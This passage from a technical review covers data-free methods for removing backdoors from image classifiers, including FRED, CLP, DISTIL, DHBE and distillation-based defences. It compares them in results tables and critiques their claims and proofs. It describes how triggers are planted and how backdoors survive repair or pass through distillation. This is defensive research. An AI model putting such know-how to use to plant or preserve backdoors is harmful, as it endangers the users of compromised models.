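Chen and colleagues conclude that L_mp mainly preserves accuracy and L_dp mainly removes the backdoor. The accuracy figures support this, but the attack figures support it less clearly. On traffic signs the two terms differ by only 0.4 points, and on faces L_mp alone reduced the attack success rate from 26.1% to 3.3%. The face results also disagree with the paper's main results for the watermark attack, where plain GMI reached 83% accuracy and a 10% attack success rate. By those figures, FRED's extra terms weakened the backdoor but did not improve accuracy.

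### Results on traffic signs

The main experiment used a classifier trained on German traffic signs and a generator trained on a Chinese traffic-sign database. Chen and colleagues planted eight kinds of backdoor, one at a time. They repaired each network with I-BAU, using 20 images for each of the 43 classes, and averaged the results over three runs. Before repair, clean accuracy was between 94% and 98%, and every attack succeeded at least 99% of the time.

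They compared FRED's images with real training images, GMI images, pixel-inverted images of the kind DeepInspect uses, and the entire Chinese database, with labels assigned by the backdoored network. The last column of the table is for CLP, a pruning method that uses no images. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent.

| Trigger | Real images | Chinese signs | Pixel inversion | GMI | FRED | CLP |
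|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few altered pixels (L₀ invisible) | 98 / 3 | 88 / 2 | 88 / 8 | 93 / 9 | 95 / 2 | 94 / 2 |
| Faint pattern (L₂ invisible) | 98 / 6 | 93 / 83 | 95 / 6 | 94 / 48 | 94 / 1 | 94 / 1 |
| Smooth pattern | 98 / 10 | 83 / 40 | 82 / 5 | 96 / 3 | 97 / 2 | 18 / 2 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 94 / 5 | 26 / 34 | 17 / 97 | 81 / 16 | 94 / 5 | 1 / 99 |
| Different for each input (IAB) | 97 / 2 | 81 / 10 | 45 / 11 | 89 / 11 | 91 / 10 | 92 / 10 |
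| Square | 96 / 1 | 40 / 6 | 45 / 16 | 86 / 10 | 94 / 6 | 81 / 23 |
| Watermark | 96 / 1 | 47 / 30 | 62 / 9 | 84 / 30 | 87 / 9 | 87 / 12 |
| Second image blended in (Blend) | 96 / 8 | 47 / 51 | 68 / 55 | 82 / 48 | 92 / 22 | 75 / 85 |

Averaged over the eight attacks, FRED leaves an accuracy of 93.0% and an attack success rate of 7.1%, compared with 96.6% and 4.5% for real images and 88.1% and 21.9% for GMI. The stability terms therefore recover much of what GMI loses. FRED matches real images exactly on WaNet, but on Blend the attack still succeeds 22% of the time, compared with 8% for real images. On the watermark attack, FRED's accuracy is nine points lower than that of real images and its attack success rate is eight points higher. Chen and colleagues describe FRED as mostly on par with clean data, which is too generous for these last two attacks.

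Small differences in the table are weak evidence because each figure is the mean of only three runs. For the smooth trigger, the paper reports an attack success rate of 10% in this table and 1% in a later test with the same number of real images.

The Chinese signs did badly even though they are real photographs and there were many more of them. One reason is that the two countries' signs do not fall into the same classes, so when the network assigned German labels to the Chinese images, some classes received few or no examples. The generator was trained on the same Chinese database, but FRED can search the generator for images of every German class.

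FRED's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the generator was trained on STL-10, a separate set of everyday photographs. With 40 images per class and nine attacks, average accuracy was 81.0% for FRED, 79.1% for GMI and 85.0% for real images. The average attack success rate was 6.1% for FRED, 10.4% for GMI and 7.1% for real images. The square trigger accounted for more than half of the difference in attack success between FRED and GMI.

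Better images also can't make up for the limits of the repair method. On a face classifier with a Blend backdoor, I-BAU left an attack success rate of 44% even with real images, and 52% with FRED's. Other methods can use the same images. When Chen and colleagues used Neural Cleanse instead of I-BAU against the faint trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 88.3% with GMI images, 28.1% with FRED's and 31.2% with real ones.

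### Pruning a backdoor without any images

CLP, the table's last column, needs no substitute set. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) presents the method, Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning, which uses only the network's weights to identify and remove suspicious channels. It relies on the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. A small trigger has to produce a large effect, so the channels that detect it should have unusually large constants.

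Computing the constant exactly is difficult, but the weights give an upper bound. For channel k in layer l of a network with ReLU units, the bound is

$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}}\;\le\;\|w_k^{(l)}\|\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma(W^{(i)})$$

where w_k are the channel's own weights and σ(W) is the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch its input. The product is the same for all channels in a layer, so CLP only has to compare the first factor, which it approximates for convolutional channels. It removes every channel whose value is more than u standard deviations above the layer's mean. On CIFAR-10, with u = 3, Zheng and colleagues reduced the average attack success rate over seven attacks from 98.7% to 2.8%, and average accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The computation took under three seconds on an ordinary processor.

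CLP did as well as FRED against the faint patterns in the traffic-sign test but failed against the smooth, WaNet and Blend triggers. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to the larger size of those triggers. To change a channel's output by 20, a trigger of norm 2 needs a channel with a Lipschitz constant of at least 10, while a trigger of norm 20 can use a channel with a constant of 1, which does not stand out from the other channels.

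This cannot be the whole explanation, because Zheng and colleagues had good results against two of the same attacks on CIFAR-10. They reduced the success rate to 0.6% for WaNet and 1.9% for Blend, with an accuracy of 94% in both cases. When Chen and colleagues tested CLP on CIFAR-10, they found accuracies of only 75% and 46%. The threshold may account for some of the difference. Zheng and colleagues recommend a u between 3 and 4, but the best value for VGG-16, an older design, was about 9. When u is too low, CLP removes ordinary channels as well. The result for WaNet on traffic signs, 1% accuracy with a 99% attack success rate, is what would happen if the pruned network assigned nearly every image to the attacker's class. Zheng and colleagues saw success rates rise to 100% in some tests when they removed almost all channels.

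A repairer with a few labelled images would notice such a collapse immediately and raise the threshold, but someone with no data has to rely on the default threshold.

### One real image per class

When the repairer has a few real images, FRED can use them through the feature-consistency loss L_con, which compares generated and real images of the same class:

$$L_{\text{con}}(z)=\sum_{x'}\big\|g_\theta(G(z))-g_\theta(x')\big\|_2$$

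The sum runs over the available real images x' of the class. The function g_θ returns the values in the network's second-to-last layer, where images of the same class tend to be close together. Chen and colleagues gave FRED one real image of each class, generated 20 more for each, and ran I-BAU on all 21 images per class. They tested one attack on each of three classifiers. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate in percent, and its last column repeats the results of FRED without any real images.

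| Classifier and trigger | 20 real images | 1 real image | 1 real + 20 from FRED | 20–40 from FRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, smooth | 98 / 1 | 93 / 100 | 98 / 0 | 97 / 2 |
| CIFAR-10, different for each input | 82 / 3 | 52 / 18 | 85 / 1 | 85 / 5 |
| Faces, watermark | 86 / 3 | 44 / 35 | 86 / 0 | 83 / 3 |

One real image per class was not enough for I-BAU. Adding the generated images made the results slightly better than with 20 real images. The last column shows that most of the improvement came from the generated images, since the real image reduced the attack success rate by only a further two to four points and raised accuracy by at most three. The test did not include Blend on traffic signs, where real data could have helped FRED the most.

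FRED also needs a public dataset similar enough to the private data to train its generator, such as celebrity photographs for a face classifier. The repairer must know what kind of data the network was trained on and be able to find more of it. That is easy for faces and road signs but may be impossible for images from a specialised industrial sensor. The generator could in principle learn a trigger from a poisoned public dataset, although Chen and colleagues found no triggers in images from a generator trained on clean public data. They also used FRED's images to harden networks against adversarial examples.

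### Restricting the trigger instead of the examples

FRED prevents the trigger search from finding ordinary perturbations by making the examples more resistant to them. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts the patterns that the search can produce. It uses a diffusion model, which starts with pure noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. The model has learned from ordinary pictures, so it tends to produce coherent shapes instead of the pixel noise that usually makes up an adversarial perturbation.

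The search considers one pair of classes at a time, a source class a and a suspected target class b. At step t, the diffusion model predicts a mean μ and a covariance Σ for the next, slightly less noisy image. DISTIL shifts the mean using gradients from the network under inspection:

$$\tilde{\mu}=\mu(x_t,t)+\Sigma(x_t,t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\log\frac{f(x_t;b)}{f(x_t;a)}+\lambda\,\eta_t$$

The middle term moves the image towards whatever makes the network classify it as b rather than a. The last term, η_t, is random noise. Adversarial perturbations often depend on precise pixel values and stop working when noise is added, whereas a trigger that the network learned in training should still work. If the network assigns the finished image to b with high confidence, the image becomes the candidate trigger for that pair. Otherwise the search starts again.

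To decide whether the network has a backdoor, DISTIL adds each candidate to held-out images of class a. The score is the average confidence in b minus the average confidence in a, and DISTIL flags the network as backdoored if any pair scores high. Only the search is data-free, although Mirzaei and colleagues use that term for the method. Scoring still requires clean images of the source classes, which a repairer without data would have to replace.

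On BackdoorBench, a standard collection of attacks and defences, DISTIL was up to 7.1% more accurate than earlier methods. It did less well on TrojAI, a set of test networks from a US government research programme on backdoors. There, it gave a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one about 78% to 85% of the time, depending on the round. The search can also be slow, since a network with 130 classes has 16,770 ordered pairs of classes. The supplement to *DISTIL* reports an average of 14.4 hours per network for the round with up to 130 classes, or 0.2 hours for a faster version.

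These are detection results. Mirzaei and colleagues also propose fine-tuning the network with the recovered trigger, but this still requires labelled examples to add the trigger to. DISTIL could therefore replace the trigger-synthesis step of a repair, but not the substitute set.

Every method that reconstructs a trigger also makes assumptions about it. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), trigger inversion gave acceptable results in more than half of the programme's rounds. But it assumes a small, consistent trigger and can struggle when several triggers lead to the same class. I-BAU, with its single δ, makes a similar assumption. This assumption may be one reason FRED left a 10% attack success rate for the traffic-sign trigger that differs for each input, although real images reduced it to 2%.

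Some recent methods do not reconstruct the trigger. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) presents TRODO, which takes images unlike the training data and alters them slightly so that the network classes them as familiar. This is easier to do with backdoored networks than with clean ones. A version that needs no training samples performed only slightly worse than the original. *TrojanDec* (Liu et al., 2025) checks each input to an image encoder, a network that turns images into features for other programs, and removes any trigger it finds. Neither method changes the network's weights, so the backdoor remains, and a trigger that gets past the check can still activate it.

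## Training a clean copy on generated data

The repairs described so far change the faulty network itself. Distillation, which Yin and colleagues used to test their inverted images, instead trains a new network, the student, to match the faulty one, its teacher, and replace it. This can repair the fault because a student copies only the behaviour that its training inputs bring out. Inputs without the trigger don't activate a backdoor, so a student trained only on them gets no examples of it.

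### Matching outputs instead of labels

A classifier first computes a raw score z_k, called a logit, for each class k. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

The temperature τ is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more equal. Distillation adjusts the student's weights to minimise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities pᵗ and the student's probabilities pˢ, averaged over the inputs:

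$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^t\,\|\,p^s)=\sum_k p^t_k\log\frac{p^t_k}{p^s_k}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal, and positive otherwise. Suppose the teacher gives a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for truck, while the student gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.2 log 2 + 0.1 log ½, or about 0.07. At a temperature of 1, its gradient with respect to the student's logits is the student's probabilities minus the teacher's, which is (0, −0.1, 0.1). A step of gradient descent therefore raises the dog logit, lowers the truck logit and leaves the cat logit unchanged.

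With the human label "cat", the usual loss would be −log 0.7, or 0.36, for both the student and the teacher. Its gradient would be (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2), so training would lower the student's scores for both dog and truck. Unlike the label, the teacher's soft outputs indicate that the picture looks more like a dog than a truck. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, which gives the less likely classes more influence.

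The teacher also produces soft outputs for images that have no correct label. A photograph of a bicycle belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but the teacher still assigns each class a probability, and the student can learn to match those probabilities.

### Real images without labels

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, repaired backdoored networks by distillation with real images but no labels. The student can't start as an exact copy of the teacher, because the divergence between their outputs and its gradient would be zero on every input and the backdoor would stay. They copied the teacher and replaced randomly chosen weights in the copy with new random values. The share of weights replaced rises from 1% in the first layer to 27% in the last blocks, but is 10% in the final classification layer. Replacing these weights damages the link between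 the trigger and the attacker's class, and distillation then restores the normal behaviour.

The share of weights replaced rises with depth because randomising early layers destroyed basic visual features without breaking that link. When Pang and colleagues reversed the order, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.6% to 86.3%. However, replacing the same share in every layer worked almost as well, with 91.4% accuracy.

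The table compares the method with repairs that use labels. All the methods had 2,500 clean images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent. Pang and colleagues averaged the figures over six attacks, with 14 backdoored networks per attack. Adversarial Neuron Pruning removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to changes in their weights.

| Repair | Labels | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
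|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.7 / 97.2 | 97.9 / 97.5 |
| Fine-tuning | yes | 92.0 / 21.3 | 99.8 / 54.9 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | yes | 91.8 / 11.3 | 99.8 / 31.8 |
| I-BAU | yes | 91.2 / 10.5 | 99.8 / 5.3 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | yes | 90.1 / 1.6 | 95.8 / 16.3 |
| Distillation | no | 91.6 / 3.7 | 97.1 / 0.5 |

Without labels, the results on CIFAR-10 were only slightly worse. On traffic signs, most of the repairs that used labels raised accuracy above that of the original network, while the student was slightly less accurate than its teacher.

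Pang and colleagues also repaired the CIFAR-10 networks with unrelated images. With 2,500 photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small everyday pictures, average accuracy was 91.1% and the average attack success rate was 15.3%. With traffic signs, accuracy averaged 82.6% and attack success 18.0%. Repair failed against some attacks. Blend still succeeded 62% of the time after repair with Tiny-ImageNet, and the warping attack WaNet succeeded 84% of the time after repair with traffic signs. A larger and more varied set of 20,000 photographs from 1,000 classes reduced the average attack success rate to 9.7%.

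More images did not always help, though. For Blend, WaNet and a trigger made of faint stripes, the attack success rate rose as Pang and colleagues added images. They suspect that some images from the internet contain light noise similar to these triggers. If so, those images activated the backdoor even though nobody had put a trigger in them.

Soft outputs helped more when the student trained on unrelated photographs than on real data. When the student received only the teacher's top class for each Tiny-ImageNet picture, accuracy fell by 2.3 points. With real CIFAR-10 images it fell by 1.1 points, because the teacher's top class was usually the right label for those images.

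### Three ways to obtain the inputs

In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) trained student networks on a single photograph. They cut it into many patches, rotated, sheared, recoloured and blended the patches with one another, and trained the student to match the teacher's outputs on the results. On CIFAR-10, the student reached 94.1% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for distillation with all 50,000 training images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were 73.8% and 78.1%. With a picture of a busy city, a student much larger than its teacher reached 69.0% on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, close to the teacher's 69.5%.

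The method needs only the teacher's outputs, so it also works for someone who can query the network but not download it. The student's accuracy depends heavily on which picture is used. In one CIFAR-100 test, a picture of animals gave 66.1% and an image of random noise gave 19.5%. An ImageNet student trained on the noise learned nothing. Patches show textures and fragments of objects but rarely whole ones. When Asano and Saeed mapped the student's internal features, the patches filled a small central region and real test images lay outside it, so the student has to extrapolate. A small student, ResNet-20, did this poorly, reaching 52.4% on CIFAR-100 with patches and 67.0% with the real images.

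**Images that cause disagreement.** *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching* (Micaelli and Storkey, 2019) introduces zero-shot knowledge transfer (ZSKT), which trains a generator together with the student. The generator learns to produce images on which the student and teacher diverge, while the student learns to reduce that divergence. Once the student and teacher agree on one kind of image, the generator moves on to another, so training concentrates on what the student has not yet learned. Micaelli and Storkey found that near the boundaries between classes, their student matched the teacher significantly better than a student distilled with real data. On CIFAR-10, the ZSKT student beat the best earlier methods that used 100 real images per class.

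However, rewarding the generator only for disagreement between the networks does not push it to produce images that resemble the training data. The networks may disagree about many strange images that never occur in use, and with more classes the student can end up training mostly on those.

**Inversion with a penalty for repetition.** Inversion keeps the images closer to the training data, but it tends to produce near-duplicates because its loss doesn't penalise them. *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes contrastive model inversion (CMI), which adds a diversity term to the loss. The loss also includes the class loss, the batch-normalisation statistics that DeepInversion uses, and a term for disagreement between teacher and student.

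For the new term, a small additional network h converts the teacher's features of an image into a list of numbers. The similarity sim of two images is the cosine similarity of their lists. For each image x, a crop x⁺ of the same image should be similar and every other image x⁻ should be different:

$$L_{\text{cr}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x,x^+)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x,x^-_j)/\tau)}\right]$$

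With τ = 1 and three other images, the loss is log 3, or 1.10, if all three are as similar to x as its own crop is. The loss falls to 0.10 if the crop has a similarity of 1 and the others have a similarity of 0. CMI makes each batch with a newly initialised generator and compares the batch's images with those stored from earlier batches, so repeating an old batch raises the loss. Removing the diversity term lowered a CIFAR-10 student's accuracy from 90.0% to 86.0%.

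CMI also limits the search for disagreement. It counts an image only if teacher and student still predict the same class for it, because Fang and colleagues found that large disagreements can come from outliers. Their benchmark compares the approaches and includes their own reruns of several older methods. The figures are the student's accuracy in percent, and the first column of figures is for the same student trained on the real, labelled data.

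| Teacher → student | Dataset | Real data | ZSKT | Adaptive DeepInversion | CMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 94.8 |
| ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 77.1 | 67.7 | 61.3 | 77.0 |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-1 | CIFAR-10 | 91.1 | 83.7 | 83.0 | 90.0 |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-1 | CIFAR-100 | 65.3 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 57.9 |

ZSKT's result of 30.2% fits the concern about strange images. CMI does better throughout, but it needs the teacher's weights and stored statistics. With the smaller networks in the last row, its result is still seven points below the result with real data. Fang and colleagues suggest that a teacher with fewer weights stores less information about its training data. More recent work adds other sources of variety. For example, *Towards Effective Data-Free Knowledge Distillation via Diverse Diffusion Augmentation* (2024) combines inversion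 and a contrastive term with a diffusion model.

These methods all aim to make an accurate copy, but that does not guarantee a clean one. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* that distillation with any of the three sources can copy the backdoor. A repair therefore needs a way to stop the student from learning it.

### DHBE: copying and suppressing at the same time

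*DHBE* (Data-free Holistic Backdoor Erasing; Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds such a safeguard to distillation that uses a generator trained to produce inputs on which the student and teacher disagree. Without the safeguard, the students had an average attack success rate of 50% across many triggers, and up to 98% for some, because this kind of training pushes the student to match the teacher on every possible input, including those with the trigger.

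DHBE trains a student S against a fixed teacher T with the help of two generators. The sample generator G produces images x, and the trigger generator G_p produces small patches p. The loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[\|T(x)-S(x)\|_1\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|S(x)-S(x+p)\|_1\big]$$

The first term is the copying loss, which uses the absolute difference between logits instead of the KL divergence. The second is large when a patch changes the student's own output. The student starts as a copy of the teacher. In each of 15,000 rounds, DHBE does the following:

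1. Update the student three times to reduce L, each time on 128 new images with patches at random positions.
2. Update the sample generator to increase the difference between teacher and student.
3. Update the trigger generator to increase the change that its patches cause in the student's output.

The third step repeatedly generates the patch that the student currently reacts to most, and the next student updates weaken that reaction. DHBE does not need to identify the real trigger or the attacker's target class.

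The two terms conflict only on images with a trigger, and λ determines which has the greater effect. Suppose a trigger raises the teacher's score for the attacker's class by 20 and the student's by r, a share q of the generated images contain the trigger, and the trigger generator has found it. The copying loss is then q(20 − r) and the second term is λr, so the total changes by (λ − q) for each unit of r. If q is smaller than λ, the student reduces its loss by bringing r down to zero. With λ = 0.1, the value Yan and colleagues used, this happens when fewer than a tenth of the generated images contain the trigger. The sample generator works against the repair, because a clean student and the teacher disagree on exactly the images that contain the trigger. In practice, any λ between 0.01 and 0.2 removed the backdoor and preserved accuracy.

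A student can learn to ignore small patches without losing its ordinary behaviour, because such patches cannot turn one class into another. DHBE's patches are 5 by 5 pixels with three colour values each, so the absolute changes add up to at most 75. Yan and colleagues estimate that it takes a total change of about 283 to turn cats into dogs, the closest pair of classes in CIFAR-10, and 870 for the average pair.

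The main tests used CIFAR-10 networks subjected to three kinds of attack, with square triggers measuring 2, 3 and 5 pixels a side. BadNets adds the trigger to 300 training images and changes their labels. The clean-label attack distorts 300 images that already belong to the attacker's class and adds the trigger without changing their labels. The Trojaning attack constructs a trigger that strongly activates ten chosen neurons, then retrains the last layer to connect them to the attacker's class.

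DHBE lowered the average attack success rate across the nine networks from 87.3% to 1.6%, and average clean accuracy from 95.0% to 94.3%. The table adds results for BadNets with the 5-pixel trigger on three other datasets: CIFAR-100, Mini-ImageNet, and photographs of 100 people from VGGFace2. Fine-tuning was given 2,000 clean images. Generative Distribution Modeling (GDM), which learns a range of possible triggers and fine-tunes the network against them, was given 1,000 clean images and the attacker's target class. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent.

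| Dataset | Before repair | Fine-tuning | GDM | DHBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nine-network average | 95.0 / 87.3 | 90.6 / 14.3 | 94.2 / 0.3 | 94.3 / 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3 / 99.8 | 68.5 / 91.5 | 76.1 / 0.0 | 75.2 / 2.6 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 68.5 / 99.2 | 56.4 / 18.1 | 68.3 / 0.1 | 64.3 / 2.6 |
| Faces | 96.8 / 100.0 | 92.2 / 14.7 | 96.1 / 0.0 | 95.8 / 0.0 |

DHBE needs no data and clearly beats fine-tuning on 2,000 images. It does not beat GDM, which is given data and the attacker's class. On Mini-ImageNet, DHBE loses four points of accuracy, while GDM loses almost none.

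A low attack success rate can also overstate how well a repair worked. Yan and colleagues pasted the same trigger into each test image nine times, so that any weak reactions that remained would add up. For three BadNets networks, the average attack success rate after fine-tuning rose from 2% with one trigger to 61% with nine. After Neural Attention Distillation it rose from 4% to 62%, and after GDM from 0.4% to 12%. After DHBE it was only 1.2% with nine triggers. This suggests that DHBE removes the reaction to the trigger instead of just weakening it, and it is stronger evidence than the standard measurement provides.

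The same settings worked on all four datasets. Results barely changed when Yan and colleagues varied the student's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.2, so someone repairing a network without data has little need to tune that rate. A run took about six hours on one graphics card. The generated images look nothing like the training images, so keeping them reveals less private information than keeping inverted images.

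DHBE's main limitation is the kind of trigger it can handle. A trigger that hides information in the last two bits of every colour value changes a CIFAR-10 image by at most 36 in total, well within DHBE's limit, but a generator of 5-pixel patches cannot produce it. Yan and colleagues therefore present DHBE as a solution for patch backdoors. They also call it the first backdoor removal method without extra training data, overlooking DeepInspect's inverted images and CLP's data-free pruning.

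### Clean & Compact: compressing the backdoor away

Phan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Clean & Compact*, use generated data in a smaller role. Their method removes the backdoor and shrinks the network at the same time, so that it fits on a device with little memory. It begins with the weights alone. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple parts, called rank components:

$$W=\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

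Component i maps the input pattern v_i to the output pattern u_i with a strength given by the singular value s_i. Suppose a layer has two components with strengths 5 and 2, and a trigger produces the input 3v₂. The layer then outputs 6u₂. Multiplying the second strength by 0.1 reduces this output to 0.6u₂, while the output for 3v₁ remains 15u₁. Phan and colleagues base their method on the observation that some components are more sensitive to triggers than others. In a real network, a component may contribute to both the backdoor and the normal task, so weakening it can reduce accuracy.

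Image networks store the weights of a convolutional layer in a four-dimensional array. The method uses a related technique, Tucker-2 decomposition, to split this array into a small core and two matrices, one for the input channels and one for the output channels. It rescales the components along both channel dimensions, then prunes some of them to save space. For example, a layer with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3-by-3 filters has 589,824 weights. Keeping 64 components along each channel dimension reduces this to 69,632, about an eighth as many.

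The synthetic data are used only after this, to fine-tune the smaller network. Phan and colleagues generate them with ZeroQ, which, like DeepInversion, fits random images to the network's batch-normalisation statistics. They then make adversarial versions of these images, without targeting any particular class. Most of these end up in the attacker's class, because the backdoor makes it the easiest to reach, so the fine-tuning can use them in place of images with the real trigger.

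Phan and colleagues present the synthetic data as a way to boost performance, which leaves open how much of the repair depends on it. In earlier work, Zheng and colleagues removed most CIFAR-10 backdoors with CLP's pruning alone, so the first stage could plausibly do much of the removal without any images. The images probably matter more for recovering accuracy after heavy compression. In Yin and colleagues' earlier pruning experiment, inverted images restored much of the lost accuracy, but they fell further behind real data as the researchers removed more filters. Neither experiment combined backdoor removal with this kind of compression, so they don't show how much the images contribute to the repair.

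Some newer distillation-based defences return to real data. Like DHBE, *BeDKD* (2025) addresses the problem that ordinary distillation can transfer the backdoor along with the normal behaviour. It uses a limited number of clean and poisoned examples to train the student to copy the teacher's normal behaviour and suppress the backdoor. Someone who has only the network would have to generate substitutes for both kinds of example.

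## Whether the substitute data pass the backdoor on

In most of the methods so far, the backdoored network helps to make the substitute set used to repair it, and this could bring the backdoor back. The network may guide the search for images, which may then put the trigger into them. If images of the attacker's class contained the trigger, fine-tuning on them would strengthen the backdoor. The network may also supply the labels, and its outputs could contain traces of the backdoor even if nobody has put a trigger in the images.

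ZSKT and CMI, the two distillation methods that generate their own images, use the network both to generate the images and to label them. FRED uses the network to guide its search for images, but the repairer chooses each image's label. Distillation on patches of a single photograph uses the network only to label the patches.

### Looking for triggers in reconstructed images

Chen and colleagues tested whether FRED's images contain triggers. They planted backdoors in traffic-sign classifiers, using invisible and smooth patterns, a square and the warping attack WaNet, then used FRED to reconstruct 100 images per class. They trained a trigger detector on real and generated traffic signs, with and without the trigger. The detector made no mistakes on a held-out test set and found no triggers in FRED's images.

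The search might still have missed triggered images that the generator could produce. To check, Chen and colleagues continued the search from each finished image, trying to make it match a copy of itself with the trigger added, but the detector still found no triggered images.

In both tests, the generator was trained on clean public images. When Chen and colleagues added an invisible trigger to 1% or 2% of those images, the detection rate stayed at zero. When they added it to half of them, the detection rate was 2%. They cite earlier research that found GANs leave out whole kinds of object, especially complex or rare ones, and conclude that an attacker would need to poison an unrealistically large share of the public data to pass the backdoor on.

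However, a trigger in half of the training images is not rare, and a faithful generator would put it in about half of its output. Either this generator could not reproduce such a faint pattern, or it produced an imperfect version that the detector, trained on exact copies, missed. A backdoored network might still respond to an imperfect version. The experiment measured only detection, so it does not show whether a repair with these images would work. It also used only one kind of trigger, and a generator might learn a bold square more easily.

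### The equilibrium argument

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why a generator trained on clean images should not produce triggers. They treat GAN training as a game between the discriminator D, which scores images from 0 to 1, and the generator G. The discriminator tries to increase the following quantity, and the generator tries to reduce it:

$$F(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{real}}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[D(x)]$$

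The game is at equilibrium when neither network could do better by changing alone. Suppose a share q of the generated images contain a trigger and are unlike any real image, while the rest match the real data. The discriminator could gain by giving the triggered images low scores, and the generator could then gain by replacing them with ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues prove that at least one network could gain q/2 or more. For example, if 2% of the images contained the trigger, training could not settle to within 0.01 of an equilibrium.

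This rules out a generator that often produces triggers, but FRED searches for particular images, so even a rare one could matter. To cover rare images, the proof makes two more assumptions. One is that a small change in the latent vector changes the image by at most L times as much. If one latent vector produces a triggered image, its neighbours then produce similar ones. The other is that latent vectors longer than some bound B produce only meaningless images. For a latent vector with p numbers, a single triggered image then implies a minimum share:

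$$q\;\ge\;\Big(\frac{1}{L\sqrt2}\Big)^{p}\,\frac{e^{-B^2/2}}{\Gamma(p/2+1)}$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With p = 100, L = 1 and B = 10 (roughly the typical length of a random latent vector of size p), the minimum share is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰². A generator could therefore produce triggered images and still be within 3 × 10⁻¹⁰² of equilibrium. No real training run could be shown to get closer than that, so the theorem gives no practical guarantee against a directed search.

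It is also doubtful that real generators reach equilibrium. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium may not exist for a single generator and discriminator. They also mention that generators leave out some objects, which suggests a shortfall, because a generator that matched its training data would include them. The experiment with half-poisoned data also suggests a shortfall, which may have kept the trigger out of the generated data, though this does not follow from the theorem.

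The proof also assumes that triggered images are at least a distance of 1 from every real image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding a white 3-by-3 square to a black background moves a colour image by about 5.2, which is far enough. A faint pattern that changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 moves it by only about 0.55, so the theorem does not cover it.

Triggers that are natural objects are a bigger problem for the argument. Suppose the trigger is a pair of sunglasses, and the public photographs used to train the generator include people wearing them. The real data then contain triggered images, and a generator at equilibrium has to produce them. FRED's search rewards high confidence in the chosen class, so it may favor images with sunglasses when it reconstructs the attacker's target person. The triggers that Chen and colleagues name in their detector test are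 all artificial, so the test does not cover this case.

### Backdoors that pass through distillation

Hong and colleagues tested whether a student network learns the backdoor, instead of looking for triggers in the images. They trained ten CIFAR-10 teachers, each with a different backdoor, and distilled each one in four ways: with 10,000 clean images from the original training data, with ZSKT, with CMI, and with patches of a single photograph.

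None of the ten backdoors passed to the student to any substantial degree when the clean images were used. Each of the three data-free methods passed on three to eight of them, with an attack success rate above 90%. The table gives the results for ZSKT with and without ABD (Anti-Backdoor Data-Free Distillation), the defence that Hong and colleagues propose. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent.

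| Trigger | Teacher | Clean images | ZSKT | ZSKT with ABD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (BadNets) | 92.1 / 99.9 | 74.6 / 4.3 | 71.9 / 96.9 | 68.3 / 0.7 |
| 3-by-3 square (Trojaning) | 93.4 / 98.7 | 72.9 / 1.7 | 80.9 / 96.8 | 71.7 / 33.3 |
| Watermark (Trojaning) | 93.8 / 100.0 | 77.5 / 11.1 | 82.7 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 22.5 |
| Blend | 93.9 / 99.7 | 78.0 / 4.3 | 77.0 / 74.4 | 71.5 / 23.1 |
| 8-by-8 square (Trojaning) | 93.7 / 99.6 | 72.6 / 17.8 | 80.5 / 57.2 | 75.2 / 9.3 |
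| Square (BadNets) | 93.4 / 97.8 | 76.2 / 9.1 | 80.8 / 37.8 | 77.9 / 1.9 |
| Clean-label | 91.2 / 94.3 | 69.4 / 2.1 | 76.8 / 17.5 | 67.4 / 10.2 |
| Few altered pixels (L₀ invisible) | 92.4 / 99.6 | 79.2 / 3.7 | 72.8 / 8.3 | 69.4 / 0.0 |
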